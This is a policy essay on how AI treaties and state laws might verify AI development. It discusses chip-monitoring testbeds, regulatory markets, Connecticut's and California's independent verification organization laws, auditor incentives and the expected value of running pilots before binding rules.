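Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that this is separate from whether the rules reduce the danger. A treaty could successfully limit the size of training runs and still fail because smaller models had become just as dangerous.

### The industry's request for tools

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon had more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

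The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, because AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

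The signatories know the hardware and how their companies use it, so their view that verification tools are missing deserves weight. That view also suits their employers, who can present a slowdown as something for governments to arrange later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no single company could afford to slow down alone. Verification would remove that excuse, if it is one, because companies that kept racing once the tools existed could not easily blame a lack of them.

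The statement can be reconciled with Scher and Thiergart's view that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because they assumed strong political will and generous access for inspectors. Foreign inspectors could count chips in American data centers next month if the US government allowed it. Most of the missing tools are ones that would let a government agree to verification without giving away its secrets.

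### Sixteen chips and an outside red team

Engineers have started to replace some of the analogies with direct tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists examples of what a government might want to check: that a data center is only running finished models, not training new ones, that it is running a particular model that passed its safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices record the network traffic, and the system repeats some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Amodo's announcement doesn't name the pilot's funders or give any results.

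Lucid Computing, a startup, is working with a government-funded research institute on a more adversarial test. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a cluster the institute uses for its ordinary work. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they are running, without revealing the model or anyone's data. The institute's red team will try to defeat the system.

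The rules for this test are unusually good. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. Lucid and the institute must agree before testing begins on how to publish the results, including failures. These rules avoid the weakness of the German trial inspection, in which nobody hid anything for the inspectors to find. But Lucid doesn't name the institute or the government that funds it, or say who pays for Lucid's own part of the work. Outsiders can't yet judge how independent or skilled the red team is.

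Lucid has also set targets that it could miss. The system must estimate the chips' computation from their power use to within 10%, and detect both an unauthorized move and network traffic above an approved limit. Lucid must also fix every serious security flaw that the red team finds. The project is due to last 18 months and has just begun, so there are no results. Lucid's announcement cites a review by Amodo, which found that most of the work to turn methods into deployed systems was behind schedule and that nobody had started red-teaming the methods that repeat declared work. The devices that Harack and colleagues thought might take several months of focused effort are evidently taking longer, though hardly anyone has made that effort.

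Lucid describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack." It can't detect undeclared chips, and nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to a data center with 100,000 chips. The target error of 10% is less than two chips' worth of computation on 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth on 100,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months, so the larger error could conceal the activity a treaty was supposed to prevent. Other evidence, such as repeated computations and network records, would have to reduce the uncertainty.

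Researchers who want to try other methods can apply to use Lucid Computing's space in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California. According to the company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, access is free for qualified researchers who commit to publishing their results. The space has one equipment cabinet, and Lucid doesn't guarantee that AI chips will be available. Tests there could still provide evidence on everyday problems, such as whether technicians can install a monitoring device without interrupting a customer's work.

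Until Amodo and Lucid publish, the measurements by Kimpson and colleagues are probably the most useful direct evidence. The results, which no study of old treaties could have produced, are discouraging for power readings alone but fairly encouraging for power readings combined with repeated computations.

A successful European test might not convince the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust a red team it didn't choose. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, has recommended using them to prepare verification measures. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, called for more testing and considered how to conduct research that both countries could trust. Chinese and American engineers could try to defeat each other's verification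 systems, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. They could begin with ordinary chips running published models, so neither side would have secrets to protect.

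## How much evidence should come before a binding rule

Verification tools for an AI treaty still need years of testing, and governments can use that time because a treaty doesn't bind them until they join it. US state legislatures moved faster on a similar idea. In 2026, three states took up an untested plan in which private organizations check AI models with a government's approval. Virginia ordered a study of it, Connecticut authorized a pilot, and California made it law. None of them had seen such an organization at work, so the plan's legal status differed among the states although the evidence for it was the same.

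### Regulators for hire

The plan grew out of a proposal called regulatory markets, first published online in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. Hadfield and Clark revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and set out the current version in a law journal article of the same name (2026). Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire the new regulators.

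Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as preventing discrimination into a test that an AI system can pass or fail. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but they don't answer to voters. That lack of accountability hardly mattered in 1836, when the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People disagree much more about when a hiring program is unfair, and Hadfield and Clark think engineers should not settle that question by choosing a statistical formula.

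Their remedy would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping financial transactions traceable.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
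4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its customers and penalizes violations.
5. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a license.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they would not compete on leniency, because a regulator whose customers missed the government's target would lose its license. The government would also have to keep the market competitive, perhaps by limiting each regulator's share of it.

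Hadfield and Clark apply the model to the danger of someone using AI to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model had to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose testing justified high confidence that the latest attacks could not make a model useful to bioterrorists. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant as it went along.

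In the 2023 summary of the model, governments license private regulators, while in the 2026 summary they "license and audit" them. Auditing is most of the government's work, because a regulator that was careful when it applied for a license can later become careless.

The main evidence for the model is an analogy with banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed many new reporting rules on banks, and private companies developed software to help banks comply. Hadfield and Clark expect a guaranteed market to attract similar investment in AI testing. But the banking software mostly automated rules that officials had already written, whereas an AI regulator would have to work out what the rules should be. The analogy supports the claim that a legal requirement creates an industry, but not that the industry will be good at this harder job.

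### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then repealed that section and replaced it with one that has "substantially similar provisions", according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The new section lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organizations and requires a policy institute at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) also lists the pilot under the second act.

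The repealed section shows how the legislature expected a pilot to work. Each applicant would list the risks it meant to check for, propose a definition of acceptable risk, and choose measures and targets. The department would then sign an agreement with each approved organization that set the scope of its work and minimum standards for its audits. An organization would have to reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, a step the three-box scheme lacks. The department could remove an organization if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm the organization was supposed to prevent, and the harm revealed a serious weakness in its methods. The section was to take effect on July 1, 2027, and the pilot was to end on June 30, 2030.

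Fathom, an organization that supports the IVO model, describes the pilot as voluntary. The repealed text offered developers a modest incentive to take part. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the developer could show the court that an IVO had verified its model against that risk. It could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

The text had a drafting fault here. It stated both rules in one paragraph, then said the paragraph did not apply to a developer that had acted recklessly or misled its verifier. The drafters presumably meant to deny such a developer any benefit in private lawsuits. Read literally, the exception also lifted the ban on using a verification against the state, so a reckless developer could argue that it was allowed to do this even though a careful one was not. A court might well reject the argument, but a second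 reader could have caught the fault in an hour.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a much bolder bill. According to legislative summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Later versions gave the job of approving certifiers to a new state commission, and then to the existing Government Operations Agency.

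The bill became law on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, the agency must take steps to select and regulate IVOs, designated for their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. It must convene working groups on standards and procedures and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The summary of the final version does not mention a presumption of reasonable care. A companion law, AB 1405, also enacted in September, requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

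California has therefore given the plan a higher legal status than Connecticut did, but removed the part with the most legal force. The two laws differ from the original proposal in similar ways.

| | Regulatory market | Connecticut's repealed text | California's SB 813, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Every company the law covers | Nobody | No duty on developers |
| Who defines acceptable risk | The government | Each applicant, with the department's approval | IVOs identify the measures; the agency sets criteria after consulting working groups |
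| What a verifier can do | Set requirements and penalize violations | Require corrections and suspend a verification | Assess risks |
| What a developer gains | Compliance with the law | Evidence for some private lawsuits | No stated legal benefit |

The second row is the most important. Hadfield and Clark justify handing power to private regulators by having elected governments decide what those regulators must achieve. If an applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, the department can refuse it, but officials with few technical staff will usually be reacting to the applicant's number.

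The first row limits what a pilot can show. Regulatory markets depend on compulsory purchases to pay for new testing tools. If only two developers volunteer in Connecticut and the verifiers can't afford to build anything, the pilot will fail even though a compulsory market might have worked. If the pilot succeeds, the reason may be that only careful developers volunteered. Either result would be weak evidence about a compulsory scheme, the version legislators would most need to understand before passing it.

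Congress could act before the states have results, because two of the three federal bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described also rely on IVOs. All three were still proposals in early December 2026. Connecticut's first text called for an evaluation by the end of 2028, and California's IVOs will probably not report before 2029, so a Congress that acted in 2027 would have no results from either state.

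### Two pilots in one act

Connecticut's second act also creates a pilot for fire inspections in apartment buildings, which is much better suited to producing evidence. The state fire marshal must choose at least three municipalities, including two with 100,000 or more residents, and establish a baseline from two years of inspection records where they exist. A working group must then compare the results with the baseline and, where practicable, with similar municipalities outside the pilot. By December 1, 2026, a month before the pilot must start, the group must specify the data it needs.

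The repealed AI section required neither a baseline nor a comparison group. It left the methods to the university institute and listed factors the institute *may* consider, such as whether the pilot met its targets, how many companies joined and how it affected innovation. The section would not prevent the institute from adopting the fire marshal's approach and starting to record serious faults in AI models now, including models whose developers are unlikely to volunteer.

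The evaluation would be due on December 31, 2028, only 18 months after the section took effect, which would limit what evaluators could learn. If the department needed six months to approve the organizations, and the organizations needed another six to verify their first models, the evaluators would have six months of experience to judge. That is enough to find out whether the paperwork makes sense, but not whether verified models cause less harm. Since the pilot was to run until mid-2030, a second evaluation in its last months would give evaluators more evidence at little cost.

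### The plan and the six claims

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coherent | Partial. The repealed Connecticut text covers changes to a verified model but has a fault in its rules on court evidence |
| Buildable | Some. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for developers |
| Operable by real staff | None from a state program |
| Resistant to evasion | None direct. Private certifiers in other fields have a mixed record |
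| Effective | None |
| Accepted as legitimate | Some. Fathom reports strong support from both parties in Connecticut, for a scheme that developers can ignore |

The early signs on staffing in Connecticut are poor. The repealed section required the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it came with no new money. The department that would judge AI verifiers also oversees concert ticket sales, e-cigarette shops and cannabis labels, and the second act adds to its work on all of these. It may still have a few excellent people for the job. Before the pilot opens, a legislator could ask the department to assess two sample applications, one of them deliberately weak.

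Effectiveness is hard to show because the government's main tool is the threat of revoking a private regulator's license. That threat is credible for self-driving cars, since accidents happen often enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's. Officials can't make that comparison when disasters are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models approved by a careful regulator causes a catastrophe, compared with one in 100 approved by a careless regulator. If each approves 20 models, the careful one has a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance. Officials looking at results alone would probably renew both licenses, and the records would differ only after a catastrophe.

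### Choosing the referee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI harms, objects that developers would choose their own verifiers. A developer that can pick among five verifiers has a reason to pick the least demanding one, which gives the other four a reason to lower their standards. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this, so their answer depends on how well the government can detect lenient verifiers.

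Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of this problem. A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate them, and for decades US rules treated highly rated bonds as safe enough for banks and other institutions to hold. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis.

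Credit rating agencies did better with ordinary corporate bonds, where they had decades of data on defaults and thousands of separate customers. Mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few large banks brought most of the business. AI verification will resemble the mortgage market in both respects. A verifier with three large developers as customers could lose a third of its income by failing one developer's model.

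Aviation is a more encouraging case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out much of its certification work, and flying became far safer during those decades. But the manufacturer pays these employees, and a congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people, found that this arrangement can put them under pressure. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA's bad certification decisions also tend to come to light, because investigators study every serious accident and airlines make millions of flights a year. An AI regulator will lack that advantage for now.

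Neither record can separate the effect of who pays from other influences. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Large factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some of almost 500 factories to a different system. In that system, auditors were chosen by lot and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Later, the auditors also earned more for being accurate. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

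This is good evidence that Weil has identified a real weakness and that a government can fix much of it. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much choosing auditors randomly contributed on its own. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the dangerousness of a model, although an AI regulator could use planted faults for the same purpose. Connecticut could adopt the whole arrangement by randomly assigning each volunteer to one of its five organizations.

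Hadfield and Clark want developers to choose their own verifiers because competition for customers is supposed to produce cheaper and better tests. If a government assigned verifiers instead, it could preserve part of that competition by sending more work to those that found the most planted faults. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate, which is closer to what the public wants from them.

### Standards that come too early

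Industry critics object that nobody yet knows how to assess AI models well enough to write standards. A law that relies on premature standards could force companies to pass poor tests and discourage anyone from developing better ones.

China provides an example of the risk. Hadfield and Clark describe how a state standards body turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A developer can easily tell whether it has complied, but Hadfield and Clark note that the tests' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A developer could also pass by training its model on questions like those in the test, without making it any safer when someone asks in a different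 way.

The objection is much weaker against what California enacted. SB 813 sets up working groups to identify standards but doesn't require developers to meet any. The objection would be stronger if a court had to presume that a certified developer was careful, or if a developer could not sell a model without a certificate. However, if insurers or government purchasers start demanding an IVO's approval, even a voluntary label can become entrenched, as the IETF's Proposed Standards did.

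Waiting for mature standards could also create a deadlock, because a startup has little reason to spend millions on better tests if nobody has to buy them. ARPA avoided this kind of deadlock with TCP/IP by paying people to implement it. Hadfield and Clark are probably right that some kind of guaranteed demand has to come before the evidence, but a publicly funded trial could provide that demand without binding anyone.

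### What a pilot is worth

Legislators deciding whether to wait for a pilot weigh the harm from a bad rule against the harm from a late one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a design has a 60% chance of working. Society gains 10 units if it works and loses 8 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth zero. A pilot delays the rule, which loses society 2 units.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
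|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 | 2.8 |
| Run a perfect pilot, then adopt only if it succeeds | 0.6 × 10 − 2 | 4.0 |
| Run a pilot that passes 80% of good designs and 30% of bad ones | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 8 − 2 | 1.84 |
| Adopt now, and repeal a failed rule at a loss of only 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

A perfect pilot is better than adopting the rule at once, because it avoids every failure. The imperfect pilot is worse than no pilot, because it causes greater losses than it prevents. This is true even though four out of five designs that pass it work, compared with three out of five before the pilot.

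Much of the pilot's lost value comes from rejecting 20% of good designs. If the pilot caught every bad design but still rejected a fifth of the good ones, it would be worth 4.8 minus the 2 for delay, or 2.8, the same as adopting the rule immediately. A trial that is too short or too small can lead people to reject something that works, as Ontario's three-month comparison might have done with the surgical checklist. Advocates of testing usually worry about the opposite error, approving something that doesn't work.

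The loss from delay matters just as much. The perfect pilot is worth running only if that loss is less than 3.2, the expected loss from failures that the pilot prevents. For the imperfect pilot, the limit is 1.04. A legislature could reduce the loss from delay by passing a lighter rule, such as a duty to report incidents, while the pilot runs. If that cut the loss from 2 to 1, the imperfect pilot would be worth 2.84, slightly better than immediate adoption.

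The last row of the table, in which a failed rule is easy to repeal, has the highest value and needs no pilot. This assumes that someone notices the failure and that the legislature acts on it. If that happens only half the time, the average loss from a failed rule rises from 2 to 5, and adopting now is worth 4.0, the same as a perfect pilot. Easy repeal, even through a sunset clause, is therefore of limited use for a rule against rare disasters, because such a rule can be failing for years without anyone knowing.

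Using the same arithmetic, reasonable people could agree on every fact about the design and still vote differently. Someone who expects dangerous models within two years might put the loss from delay at 5. Even a perfect pilot would then be worth only 1, which favors adopting now. Someone who thinks a bad rule would cripple an important industry might put the loss from failure at 20. Adopting now would then be worth −2, and even the imperfect pilot, at 0.4, would be slightly better than doing nothing.

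Nobody can say that a governance design has a 60% chance of working, so the break-even points are more useful than the totals. With the other numbers unchanged, adopting now beats a perfect pilot only if the design is more than 75% likely to work. A legislator can still ask whether untested designs of this sort succeed more than three times in four.

### When repeal stops being cheap

How hard an IVO law is to undo depends heavily on how much a verification counts in court or in the market. Connecticut's pilot will expire if the new section keeps the original end date, and California could repeal SB 813 without disrupting any developer's business. Both states risked little by acting before they had evidence, and their laws may produce some, though a bad verifier could still give customers false confidence.

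The presumption of reasonable care in California's early bill would have been much harder to undo. If an injured person had lost a lawsuit because a careless verifier certified the model, repealing the law would not normally reopen the case. California was right to drop the presumption, at least until someone has measured how often certified models are unsafe.

A compulsory market would gradually become hard to repeal. Hadfield and Clark want the requirement to attract investors, and those investors would lose money if it ended. After five years, firms with thousands of employees would depend on the law for their income, and they would know more about it than the officials reviewing it. The guaranteed demand meant to pay for better tests would therefore also make the scheme hard to end if the tests turned out to be poor.

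This gives legislators a reason to hold an audit trial with planted faults before anyone's income depends on the law. Congress could also give certificates no legal effect until at least two verifiers have reached a set score in such a trial. This would delay only the part of the law that is hardest to reverse.
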